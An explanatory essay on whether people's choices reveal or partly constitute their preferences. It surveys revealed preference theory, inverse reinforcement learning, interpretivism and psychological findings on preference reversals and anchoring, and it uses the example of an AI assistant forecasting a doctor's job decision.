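# Whether human choices are evidence of preferences or partly constitute them

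## What does it mean for a choice to reveal or make a preference?

People's choices and preferences usually go together. Someone who takes the train when she could have flown probably preferred the train. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what links the two. On the evidential view, the preference exists independently of the choice, and the choice is evidence of it. On a constitutive view, choosing is part of what makes it true that the person prefers the option, values it or has reason to pursue it. The difference matters most when someone else, such as a relative or doctor, or a computer program that predicts choices, would act on a person's preferences without waiting for her to choose.

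Suppose Ana, a doctor, has two job offers, one at the hospital in her home town, near her parents, and the other a research post abroad. She has until Friday to reply and has not yet decided. She uses an AI assistant that has detailed information about her and contains a preference model, a system that predicts what a given person would choose or approve of. The assistant predicts with 95% confidence that she will take the research post. It is well calibrated, so about 95% of the predictions it makes with that confidence come true.

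Improving the forecast from 95% to 100% would not make Ana's decision a formality. The forecast covers only what she will do by Friday. It doesn't establish which post she ranks higher, because people sometimes pick what they rank lower when they are tired or misinformed. It also doesn't establish which post would be better for her. And Ana would still have to tell the institute abroad that she is coming.

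### The basic terms

A choice is the act of taking one of the options a person believes are open to her. A preference is her ranking of one option above another, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are evaluations because they concern what is worth having or doing, subjective because they belong to a particular agent, and comparative because they rank one thing against another. "Ana wants to live near her parents" does not state a preference in this sense, because it ranks nothing and leaves out everything else she cares about. She can badly want to live near them and still prefer the research post.

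Value is what makes an option good, or good for someone. What Ana values is a fact about her, and she could be wrong about whether those things are valuable. A reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang (2020) gives the example of a boulder that falls onto a path and so creates a reason to swerve. If Ana's father were ill, that would be a reason for her to stay at home whether or not she had thought about it.

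A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that higher numbers go to outcomes the person prefers. When she is unsure how things will turn out, the standard theory multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability she gives it, and adds up the results:

EU(option) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Suppose Ana's utilities are 10 for a successful stay abroad, 6 for the hospital post and 0 for an unsuccessful stay abroad. If she puts the chance of success at p, the research post has an expected utility of 10p, and according to the theory she prefers it whenever p is above 0.6. The numbers themselves mean little, since doubling them all and adding five to each would leave the threshold at 0.6.

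We need not read such numbers as amounts of satisfaction. Buchak explains in *Decision Theory* that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if someone's preferences between gambles obey certain axioms, then some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility. Philosophers still disagree about whether the preferences define that function or merely allow an observer to discover it. They also disagree about whether it corresponds to anything psychologically real, such as strength of desire. The same two questions arise about preference itself, namely whether choices define it or reveal it, and whether there is anything in the mind for them to reveal.

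### Evidence, cause and part

A doctor can treat a fever as evidence of an illness because the illness causes it. The illness was there before anyone took a temperature, and it would still be there if a tablet brought the fever down. By contrast, when Ana and her employer sign a contract, their signing is the making of the contract. It does not reveal a contract that already existed or start a process that later produces one.

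Causing a result is easily confused with being part of it, because both "bring it about". Essert (2015), in *Legal Powers in Private Law*, distinguishes them with two dinner invitations. When a homeowner invites a guest, the invitation itself turns what would have been a trespass into a lawful visit. Someone who praises the guest to a neighbour can also get the guest lawfully into a house, but only by causing the neighbour to issue an invitation.

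Philosophers often call the non-causal relation grounding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) uses the example of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. The picketing does not cause the strike, which was caused earlier by such things as how the employer handled payroll deductions and benefits. The picketing is also only part of what makes it a strike, because the picketers must work for the company too. The claim that choices partly constitute preferences uses "partly" in this sense. Ana's choice might be one part of what makes up her preference, and her tastes and history the rest.

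The drivers could also have gone on strike without picketing, by following every safety rule so carefully that work slowed drastically. Similarly, even if Ana's choosing helps make up her preference, something else might have been able to do so. Someone who wants to show that a forecast can never stand in for a choice must also show that nothing else could have.

One act can be evidence of one fact, a cause of another and part of a third. Ana's signature may be evidence that she already ranked the research post higher last week, and it may cause her to feel fonder of that post next month. It is also part of what obliges her to turn up in September. The question of whether her choice reveals or makes her preference is therefore incomplete until we specify which fact is in dispute and at what time.

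### Six claims that people run together

People who say that a choice "shows" or "makes" what someone wants may mean any of six things. The list gives each claim and what it would imply for Ana's assistant.

1. To prefer an option is simply to choose it, or to have a disposition to choose it. The assistant's forecast of Ana's choice would then already be a forecast of her preference, with nothing further behind the choice to get wrong.
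2. A person's preferences are whatever ranking makes best sense of her choices taken together. The assistant could then be right that Ana prefers the research post even if, on a bad Friday, she signs for the hospital.
3. Choosing an option causes a person to like it more afterwards. Ana's contentment abroad a year from now would then be poor proof that the assistant had judged her earlier preference correctly.
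4. Deciding settles what a person's reasons had left open, or gives her a reason that she did not have before. The assistant could know every reason that Ana has on Thursday and still lack something that only her decision will supply.
5. The fact that a person chose an outcome is part of what makes it valuable to her. If the assistant accepted the research post on Ana's behalf, she might get something worth less to her than the same post accepted by her own choice.
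6. Choosing authorises other people to act. However accurate its forecast, the assistant would need Ana's word before it could accept in her name.

Most of these can be true together. The idea that a preference is identical to a choice, associated with the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 programme, conflicts most sharply with the evidential view. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) sets out the common objection that nothing causes itself, so if a diner's preference for the vegetarian dish just is the choice of that dish, the preference cannot explain the choice. For a similar reason, the choice could not be evidence of a preference distinct from itself. Defining preference by what a person *would* choose reduces the conflict. Ana's signature is then evidence of a standing disposition, as a glass's breaking is evidence that it was fragile, and the remaining dispute is over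 whether some state of mind underlies the disposition.

This position is easy to confuse with a more modest one, in which an economist may accept only choices as evidence but still think they are evidence of something else. The more modest position is compatible with the evidential view. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) compare it to archaeology, which uses old pots and other remains as evidence for theories about how people lived.

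The claim about making best sense of choices is compatible with both the evidential and the constitutive view. It belongs to what Buchak calls the interpretive use of decision theory, in which an observer works out a person's beliefs and desires from what she does. In Buchak's example, someone generally gets up at seven to run but sometimes oversleeps. We would say that she prefers to exercise in the morning, and treat the missed runs as lapses. A strict definition of preference as choice doesn't allow for lapses, so it conflicts with this claim. If the interpreter is discovering a ranking that already existed, the evidential view is right. If having a preference consists only in being best interpreted as having it, Ana's choice on Friday is both evidence of the pattern and a small part of it. Functionalists take a position in between. They hold that a preference is whatever inner state ranks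 options and moves the person to act. On their view, that state is real and causes choices, but its role is what makes it a preference.

The claim that choosing something causes a person to like it later is causal rather than constitutive, so it is compatible with the evidential view. If Ana forms a new attitude next month, that does not change what she preferred last week. But an observer has to keep track of dates, because what she says after a year abroad is primarily evidence of her attitudes at the time she says it.

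Whether a choice could settle a person's preferences depends on the state of their ranking beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several ways in which a ranking can have a gap. Ana may not have reflected enough, in which case there may be exactly one ranking for her to discover. There may instead be several ways to fill the gap, with nothing yet determining which. Or she may be unable to compare closeness to her parents and scientific work on one scale. The evidential view fits the first case. In the second, Robert Nozick's suggestion could apply. The philosopher proposed that reasons come without fixed weights and that a person assigns the weights while deciding.

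Creating a new reason is a stronger idea, though people often create reasons in ordinary ways. If Ana ships her furniture abroad, she acquires a reason to follow it, just as the boulder gives a traveller a reason to swerve. Chang reserves the term "normative power" for creating a reason by willing it. Promising and consenting are the standard candidates, and her account of commitment extends the idea to a person's own choices between options. Someone could accept all this and keep the evidential view of preference, as long as she did not also assume that preferences always change along with reasons.

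The claim about the value of having chosen is also compatible with the evidential view, if we describe the options fully enough. Dietrich and List discuss an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when offered only the medium and the small. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices, but a ranking of apples together with the circumstances of taking them might. Ana may likewise distinguish "the research post, which I chose" from "the research post, which my assistant picked for me", and she can rank these two before Friday. Her choosing would then be part of what she values, but her preference for choosing would have existed before she chose.

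Authority is a separate matter, because it concerns what other people may do, not what Ana ranks higher. On Essert's account, a person exercises a legal power by communicating an intention to change the legal situation, and private psychological facts do not change it. If Ana secretly preferred the hospital but signed for the research post, her contract would normally still bind her, whereas a strong preference she never voiced would bind nobody. A promise can both give Ana a reason and give the institute a claim on her, which is partly why creating reasons gets confused with authorising others. But a person can create a reason without authorising anyone. Chang observes that promising seems to require someone else to understand what is going on, whereas a person alone on a deathbed can forgive an old enemy and so gain a reason to regard him differently. If decisions do create reasons, Ana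 might acquire one on Thursday night without telling anyone, but the institute would still have to wait for her reply.

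## Can preferences be worked out from behaviour alone?

Much of the information Ana's assistant has about her is a record of what she did, such as the jobs she applied for and the invitations she turned down. Economists have tried for longer than anyone else to infer from such records how a person ranks her options, starting with what people buy.

### Samuelson's programme

In the 1930s economists explained purchases by supposing that shoppers maximise utility, which nobody knew how to measure. In 1938 Samuelson proposed starting again by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He wanted to state restrictions on purchases themselves, which anyone can observe.

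The best known of these restrictions is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. According to the axiom, she will not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

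Suppose a shopper has £10 a week to spend on fruit. In the first week apples cost £1 a kilo and oranges £2, and she buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 of oranges. In the second week the prices swap. The table gives the cost of that basket and of two others she might buy in the second week.

| Basket | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg apples, 4 kg oranges (bought in week 1) | £10 | £8 |
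| 1 kg apples, 8 kg oranges | £17 | £10 |
| 4 kg apples, 2 kg oranges | £8 | £10 |

If she switches to 1 kilo of apples and 8 of oranges, she satisfies the axiom. She could have bought her old basket for £8, so she reveals a preference for the new one. Her week 1 choice doesn't contradict this, because the new basket would have cost £17 then, more than she could spend. If she switches to 4 kilos of apples and 2 of oranges, she violates the axiom. She could again have bought her old basket for £8, but in week 1 she could have bought this new basket for £8 and chose the old one instead. Each basket is now revealed preferred to the other.

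The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time, so it misses longer loops, in which someone reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Hendrik Houthakker closed that gap in 1950 with a stronger axiom. In 1967 Sydney Afriat dealt with the realistic case in which an economist sees only a limited number of purchases. He proved that some utility function fits them all exactly when one can find a utility number U for each purchase, and a positive number λ for what an extra pound was worth to the shopper at the time, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

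Uˢ − Uᵗ ≤ λᵗ × (cost of basket s at prices t − cost of basket t at prices t)

We can apply this to the fruit example, setting both λs to 1 for simplicity. For the consistent shopper, U² − U¹ can be at most 17 − 10 = 7, and U¹ − U² can be at most 8 − 10 = −2. So her second basket must have between 2 and 7 units more utility than her first, and any number in that range works. For the inconsistent shopper, both differences must be −2 or less, which is impossible because each basket would have to be worse than the other, and changing the λs to other positive numbers would still require both differences to be negative.

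A failed test doesn't show what went wrong. The shopper's tastes may have changed between the two weeks, or two people may have taken turns shopping. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that the purchases of whole households often fail such tests when economists treat the household as one agent, and that researchers have therefore turned to models in which members have their own preferences and bargain with each other.

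Beck observes that a programme meant to rid economics of utility ended up supplying tools for deriving utility functions from choices. Economists who define preference as choice read such a function as a summary of what a shopper does or would buy. Those who infer a mental state from her purchases read it as an estimate, possibly mistaken, of how she evaluates the goods. The mental reading now seems to dominate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, and Samuelson himself may have come to accept it. Both groups can use the same data and theorem, but they differ on whether an interview or a brain scan is relevant. Such evidence might correct an estimate of what someone prefers, but it has no bearing on a summary of what she buys.

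### Beliefs, duties and menus

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman have been the most persistent critics of the idea that preference is choice. They object mainly that choices depend on more than preferences, so the same choice is consistent with different preference rankings.

Choices also depend on beliefs. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because he believes it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make poor predictions about what he eats next. To infer Sam's preference from what he ate, the observer has to know what he believed he was eating.

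Duty also makes it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, discusses Hausman's example of Jill, who drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. We can say that she preferred wine but kept her promise, or that, given her promise, she preferred water. Fanciullo thinks both are correct, in different senses of "prefer". In the first sense, a preference reflects only what attracts or repels Jill, and in the second it reflects everything that moves her to act. We can infer a preference of the second kind from her choice, but little about whether she would have enjoyed the wine.

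The third factor is the menu. Sen's polite guest won't take the largest apple, so he chooses medium over small when the plate also holds a large one, and small over medium when it doesn't. This violates the weak axiom as it applies to menus, but nobody would call him confused. As Nuno Martins explains, Sen calls theories that check choices only against other choices the "internal consistency" approach. To tell whether the guest's choices are consistent, we have to look beyond them to his manners.

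Sen thought that economists used a single preference ranking for too many purposes. In a passage from "Rational Fools" (1977), which the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he says the ranking is supposed to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what she should do and describe what she actually does. He wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

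Recent defenders of revealed preference concede part of this. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need some information about beliefs, but only to describe the options. Sam's option, for example, is described as something he took for avocado. Her second rule, as Beck reports it, is that a description should include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the choice. Jill's option then becomes "water, after promising to stay sober". Thoma argues that when options are described this way, a preference can still be nothing more than a choice between them.

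Thoma also gives a positive reason for leaving motives out. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), she points out that people choose in many ways, sometimes from habit or impulse and sometimes after long thought, and that researchers have applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons. A theory about choices alone covers all these cases. A theory that treats preferences as mental states would have to assume that a coffee drinker has a preference for coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes that detailed. Vredenburgh's *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020) responds to the objection that a choice cannot explain itself. She rejects the view of explanation behind this objection and argues that a theory can explain by unifying many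 separate facts.

Beck replies that Thoma's second rule lets motives back in, because the features that would change someone's choice are the features she cares about. This seems a little hasty, since an observer could learn that promises matter to Jill by comparing dinners with and without a promise, and never ask why they matter. But he would need to see both kinds of dinner. In another of Thoma's examples, which Beck discusses, a woman drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, when she wants steady nerves. Someone who watched her only on ordinary days could account for everything he saw by ranking coffee first, but he would wrongly expect her to drink coffee before her next meeting. A defender of the behavioural view can reasonably say that her preference includes what she *would* choose before a meeting, but the observer's record doesn't contain that choice, so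 he has to infer it from some idea of what is going on inside her.

This hardly matters for groceries, because people buy them every week in all sorts of circumstances. Hédoin (2016) concludes in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* that the modern theory escapes part of Sen's critique, but that the critique still applies outside consumer choice and markets, particularly where people's preferences are incomplete. Ana's decision is such a case. She has never had to choose between her parents and a research career before, so there is no pattern of similar choices to summarise.

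### How machines infer preferences

Computer scientists face the same problem when they want a machine to learn what someone wants by watching her. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns to act in ways that earn high rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behaviour and infers the reward function she seems to be pursuing.

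The machine could simply copy her instead. But a copy makes her mistakes and is no guide in a situation she never met, whereas a machine that knew her goal could pursue it there, perhaps better than she could. The earliest methods, from around 2000, looked for the reward function under which the person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. That works badly for people who make mistakes, so later methods usually assume that people choose noisily, taking better options more often but not always. For two options A and B, with utilities uA and uB, the usual formula is

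P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

Here P(A) is the probability of choosing A, and b measures how reliably the person follows her utilities. When b is 0 she chooses at random, and when b is very large she almost always chooses the option with higher utility.

Suppose Ana chooses soup over salad on 73% of her visits to the canteen. If b is 1 and the soup is 1 unit better, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. If b is 0.1 and the soup is 10 units better, the result is the same, because the formula depends only on the product of b and the gap in value. Ana may be a fairly careful chooser who slightly prefers soup, or a careless one who strongly prefers it, and observing more choices between the same two dishes will not show which.

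This is a smaller problem if b stays the same, because the units of utility are arbitrary. If Ana also takes tea over coffee 88% of the time, b times that utility gap is about 2, so her preference for tea over coffee is twice as strong as her preference for soup over salad, for any positive b. But if b varies, an assistant that compares Ana with a colleague, or Ana rested with Ana after a night shift, cannot tell a weaker preference from a more careless choice. The formula also allows b to be negative. If b is −1 and soup is 1 unit worse than salad, the formula still gives a 73% chance of choosing soup, but now Ana prefers salad and tends to choose against her own preference.

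The formula also treats mistakes as random, but many are not. Someone who intends to give up smoking but lights a cigarette every evening does not seem to be making random errors. A machine that assumes his errors are random will infer that he is very fond of cigarettes and does not want to stop.

### Three readings of one behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a formal version of this difficulty. They model a person as a reward function R and a "planner", which stands for everything that leads from what she wants to what she does, including her biases. Feeding the reward function into the planner gives her policy, a list of what she does in every situation. They suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, and so can predict her perfectly, and only has to work out which planner and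 reward function produced it.

Ben rides the lift to his office every morning and tells colleagues at lunch that he ought to use the stairs. A perfectly rational Ben with reward function R would do this if R assigned high reward to both actions. An anti-rational Ben would do the same with the reward function −R, because he always does whatever he values least. A third Ben values nothing and follows a fixed rule that includes both actions. All three behave identically in every possible situation, so no further observation can distinguish them. Asking Ben wouldn't help, because his answers are part of the behaviour.

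Most of us would prefer a fourth account, on which Ben wants to take the stairs but gives in to laziness when the lift doors open. Scientists normally choose the simplest theory that fits the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule doesn't favour the fourth account over the three odd ones. They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that fits Ben can be turned into his policy by one short step, feeding the reward function into the planner, so no account can be much shorter than the policy. The three odd accounts are hardly longer than the policy, since each consists of the policy plus a line or two of code, such as "give one point for whatever the policy does". They are therefore among the simplest accounts available. Simplicity also can't separate the sensible account from its mirror image, because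 reversing the signs of the reward and the planner adds very little to the program.

The sensible account is probably longer than any of the three, because it has to specify how strong each of Ben's biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many details like that.

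The theorem assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character. Half of the theorem is also easy to prove, as the authors say, because a planner that ignores the reward function will fit any reward function. But the practical consequence is serious if a machine makes no assumptions about how Ben's wants lead to his actions. For anything it might do on his behalf, some reward function consistent with all his behaviour makes his loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

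Every result showing that a reward function *can* be recovered depends on added assumptions. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that if a person always acts optimally, watching her in a wide enough range of environments removes the ambiguity, apart from the harmless choice of units. Other researchers specify particular biases in advance, such as giving too little weight to the future, and estimate these together with the preferences. A 2019 method starts from the assumption that a person is close to noisily rational, then adjusts its model of how she plans until it fits her systematic mistakes. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues surveyed the field and still took the theorem to mean that nobody can learn both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from observation without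 normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann use this term for assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

We can rule out the anti-rational Ben by assuming only that people usually act to get what they want, and hardly anyone would object to that. It is harder to choose between the rational Ben, who likes the lift, and the lazy Ben, who wishes he used the stairs. People who know him well could disagree, and the answer affects whether a machine should remind him about the stairs. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge one another's rationality and often agree, which means they must share some assumptions. But they also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which participants changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle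 was the rational one.

A company that only wants to predict what users will do, or to keep them clicking, does not need to know which preferences are really theirs. Franklin and colleagues report that designers of recommender systems have largely stopped relying on users' own ratings, because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better than ratings do.

### Preferences as the best interpretation

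Interpretivists question the assumption we have made so far, that one account of Ben is true and the difficulty lies in finding it. They hold that to have a preference is just to be best interpreted as having it, so there is no further fact for the observer to miss. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis are the usual sources for this idea. In a 1974 paper that Thoma quotes, Lewis called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". He meant that it sets out in an orderly way what everyone already takes for granted about how belief and desire lead to action.

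Davidson argued similarly about consistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he compared preference with length. If one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If someone's measurements came out otherwise, we would say he wasn't measuring length. Davidson thought "preferred to" works the same way. If we interpret someone as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, we have probably misinterpreted her.

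This changes what Armstrong and Mindermann's result means. If preferences are hidden facts, a normative assumption is a guess about them that behaviour can never confirm. For an interpretivist, the assumption that people mostly act sensibly on their wants is part of what we mean by "want". On this view, a reward function that someone always acts against does not describe his preferences at all, so the anti-rational Ben is not a rival hypothesis that we have failed to exclude.

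A drawback of interpretivism is that some questions about preference may have no answer. If liking the lift and wishing for the stairs make equally good sense of everything Ben does, an interpretivist must say it is indeterminate which he prefers. And if Americans and Indians would make sense of him differently, the interpretivist must either explain why one way is better or accept that what he prefers depends on who is interpreting. Davidson's comparison with length is also open to challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone choosing between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green one and the third to the first for its blue one. Her preferences are circular, yet we can easily understand each one. An interpretivist can allow a few such loops in an otherwise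 coherent person, but then consistency is only an aim of interpretation, not a strict condition on having preferences.

Although interpretivism is a constitutive view, it gives no single act of choosing a special role. Ana's signature on Friday is one of thousands of things she has said and done, and the best interpretation of her will usually be the same with or without it. It could decide between the two readings if they were otherwise equally good, but so could a remark she made to her sister the week before. Many interpretivists would also count what Ana is disposed to do, including what she would sign if Friday came. In that case, the pattern that makes up her preference already exists on Thursday, and an assistant that knew the whole pattern and interpreted it well could know which post she prefers before she signs.

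## Do people have preferences before they are asked to choose?

An assistant that knew everything Ana is disposed to do would still have trouble telling which job she prefers if her dispositions conflicted. She might pick the research post if asked which job she wanted, yet accept a lower salary for the hospital post than for the research post. Since the 1970s psychologists have documented many conflicts of this kind, and some have concluded that people often have no ranking until a question makes them form one. They call the result a constructed preference, meaning one that a person forms in response to a question and that depends on how the question is asked.

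### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. This was one pair:

| Bet | To win | To lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | gain of $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | gain of $3.94 |

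About an hour later, the students imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If both answers came from a single ranking, the bet a student had chosen would also get the higher price. But 127 students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. They don't seem to have been indifferent, since they rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

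Slips alone don't explain these answers. Students chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of all the answers, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested the idea that each student has a true ranking and sometimes misreports it. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safer bet, one can calculate p(1 − p) from how often each combination of answers occurs, whatever the error rates in choosing and pricing. This product cannot exceed 0.25, but the students' answers gave 0.295, so the model does not fit them.

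In a smaller experiment with real payoffs, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two bets three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and finally 550. Going by his final answers, he would buy the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer bet he preferred, and sell that back for 400. He would then own neither bet, have 150 fewer points and be willing to repeat the same trades. The experimenters pointed out the inconsistency to eleven students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three only after hearing how they could lose points in this way, and two refused to change anything. The nine who changed an answer may have corrected a mistake, or they may have formed a new preference under pressure.

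In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, with a professional dealer, a roulette wheel and the players' own money. Forty-four people finished at least one game, including seven who worked as dealers themselves. When players chose the safer of two favourable bets, they priced the long shot higher 81% of the time, but when they chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 10% of the time. The game also included unfavourable bets, which players would pay to avoid. If players had asked high prices only because they enjoyed gambling, the reversals should have disappeared for these bets, but they occurred in the opposite direction.

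The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the result, which they thought threatened the theory of choice. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) lists explanations that would have made the result harmless to economics. The stakes might have been too low, people might have treated the request for a price as an invitation to haggle, or they might have distrusted the experimenters for being psychologists. Grether and Plott paid real money, removed the language of buying and selling for some participants, and let people say they were indifferent. The reversals persisted, and by Grether and Plott's measure they were more common with real money than without it.

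Another possibility was that people's preferences between bets are circular. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), tested this by adding a sure sum between the two prices. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. If she would also take a sure $5 over the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot by her own standards. If she would take the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safer bet, her preferences are circular. The researchers concluded that circular preferences could not adequately explain the reversals, and that the main cause was the overpricing of long shots.

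This gives the evidential view some support. Perhaps people rank the bets, and their choices reflect the ranking accurately while their prices distort it. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested that someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and lowers it too little to allow for the odds. (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports evidence against the current version of this mechanism.) In the casino study, they wrote that such shortcuts can do "an injustice to his underlying system of values". But their own data make it hard to treat choices as accurate. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the amounts people could lose affected only their choices and the amounts they could win affected only their prices, so neither would accurately represent the preferences of someone who cares about both.

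### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

The students pricing bets were at least responding to features of the bets, but Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), found that an irrelevant number could also affect what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, students wrote down whether they would buy it for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to a real sale. Students with digits in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students would pay more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines than for the ordinary one.

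Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people have a range of acceptable prices. Say a student's range is $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the better one. At $40 she would refuse the ordinary wine. At $25 the price falls within her range, so something irrelevant may decide her answer. If she says yes, she will take the ordinary wine to be worth at least $25 to her and the better wine to be worth more, so her later answers will be orderly even though the first was arbitrary.

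If so, passing the economists' tests of consistency is weaker evidence of settled tastes than it seems. The fruit shopper who satisfied the weak axiom may have already known how much she liked oranges, or she may have decided one week for little reason and remembered her decision.

In another experiment, 90 students stated how much money they would need to listen again to an unpleasant sound they had just heard. Those with higher social security numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and the others for $3.55. The number changed how they traded annoyance for money, but it made no detectable difference when they ranked the sound against other nuisances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. Arbitrary prices still affect preferences, since someone who pays $25 for wine ranks the wine above whatever else she could do with $25.

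In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, the same three researchers asked some students whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them. The first group then offered money for a reading, while the second asked to be paid. These students seem not to have known beforehand whether the reading would be a treat or a chore.

Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe one replication that found an effect for five of six products, another that found none, and a failed replication with unpleasant sounds. They ran three new experiments with consumer products and found the effect in each. Across the five product studies they pooled, the average correlation between the irrelevant number and the offer was 0.27,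 compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the products in the original. Increasing the number by a dollar raised offers by about 23 cents. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 measured effects on judgments of all kinds, reports a large effect overall, but a smaller one or none when the number was random or people had incentives to answer well. The keyboard experiment had both a random number and such incentives. Irrelevant numbers probably affect what people will pay, but threefold differences look exceptional.

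### How a person might assemble an answer

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory in 2007 to explain why people ask more for a mug they own than they would pay to get one. According to the theory, people set a price by querying their memory for reasons in sequence. An owner first looks for reasons to keep the mug and then for reasons to prefer the money, while a buyer starts with reasons to keep her money. Recalling the first set of reasons interferes with recalling the second, so each finds more reasons for the option she considered first, and her price reflects the balance of reasons.

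The three researchers had people list their thoughts while deciding and found this pattern. They then told some people to answer the queries in the opposite order, and the gap between owners' and buyers' prices largely disappeared. This result is better evidence than the lists alone, because people could have decided first and then listed reasons to match.

Ana will start with reasons to stay if her mother asks what she would miss at home, and with reasons to leave if the director of the institute asks what she hopes to discover. Both conversations draw on things she already cares about, but they may lead her to different answers.

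Decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, describes deliberation from moment to moment. As a person's attention moves between features of her options, whatever she is thinking about pushes her towards one option or the other. The pushes accumulate, and she chooses when the total reaches a threshold. A simple version for two options is

P(t + 1) = (1 − d) × P(t) + v(t)

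Here P is how far Ana leans towards the research post, and it is negative when she leans towards the hospital. The variable v is the push she receives at each moment, and d is how quickly earlier pushes fade.

Suppose nothing fades, so d is 0. At each moment Ana thinks about her research with probability 0.6, which adds 1, or about her parents with probability 0.4, which subtracts 1. She decides when the total reaches 3 or −3. If she starts from 0, she chooses the research post 77% of the time. If her father has just phoned and she starts from −2, she chooses it only 37% of the time. The call matters much less if she takes longer over the decision. With thresholds of 10 and −10, she chooses the research post 98% of the time from a start of 0 and 96% of the time from −2.

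Query theory suggests that a question can change how Ana's attention divides, which weakens the claim that the patient Ana discovers a preference already present in that division. If her mother's phrasing leads her to think about her parents 60% of the time, the patient Ana will choose the hospital in 98% of cases. Thinking for longer corrects for a bad start, but not for a question that keeps directing her attention the same way.

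### The case for preferences that were there all along

Plott came to think that reversals show inexperience. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have stable preferences but need practice to act on them. Someone new to a task responds on impulse, with little grasp of the consequences. As she repeats it and sees the results, her choices become steadier and reflect what she wants. Later, she takes into account that other people are choosing sensibly too.

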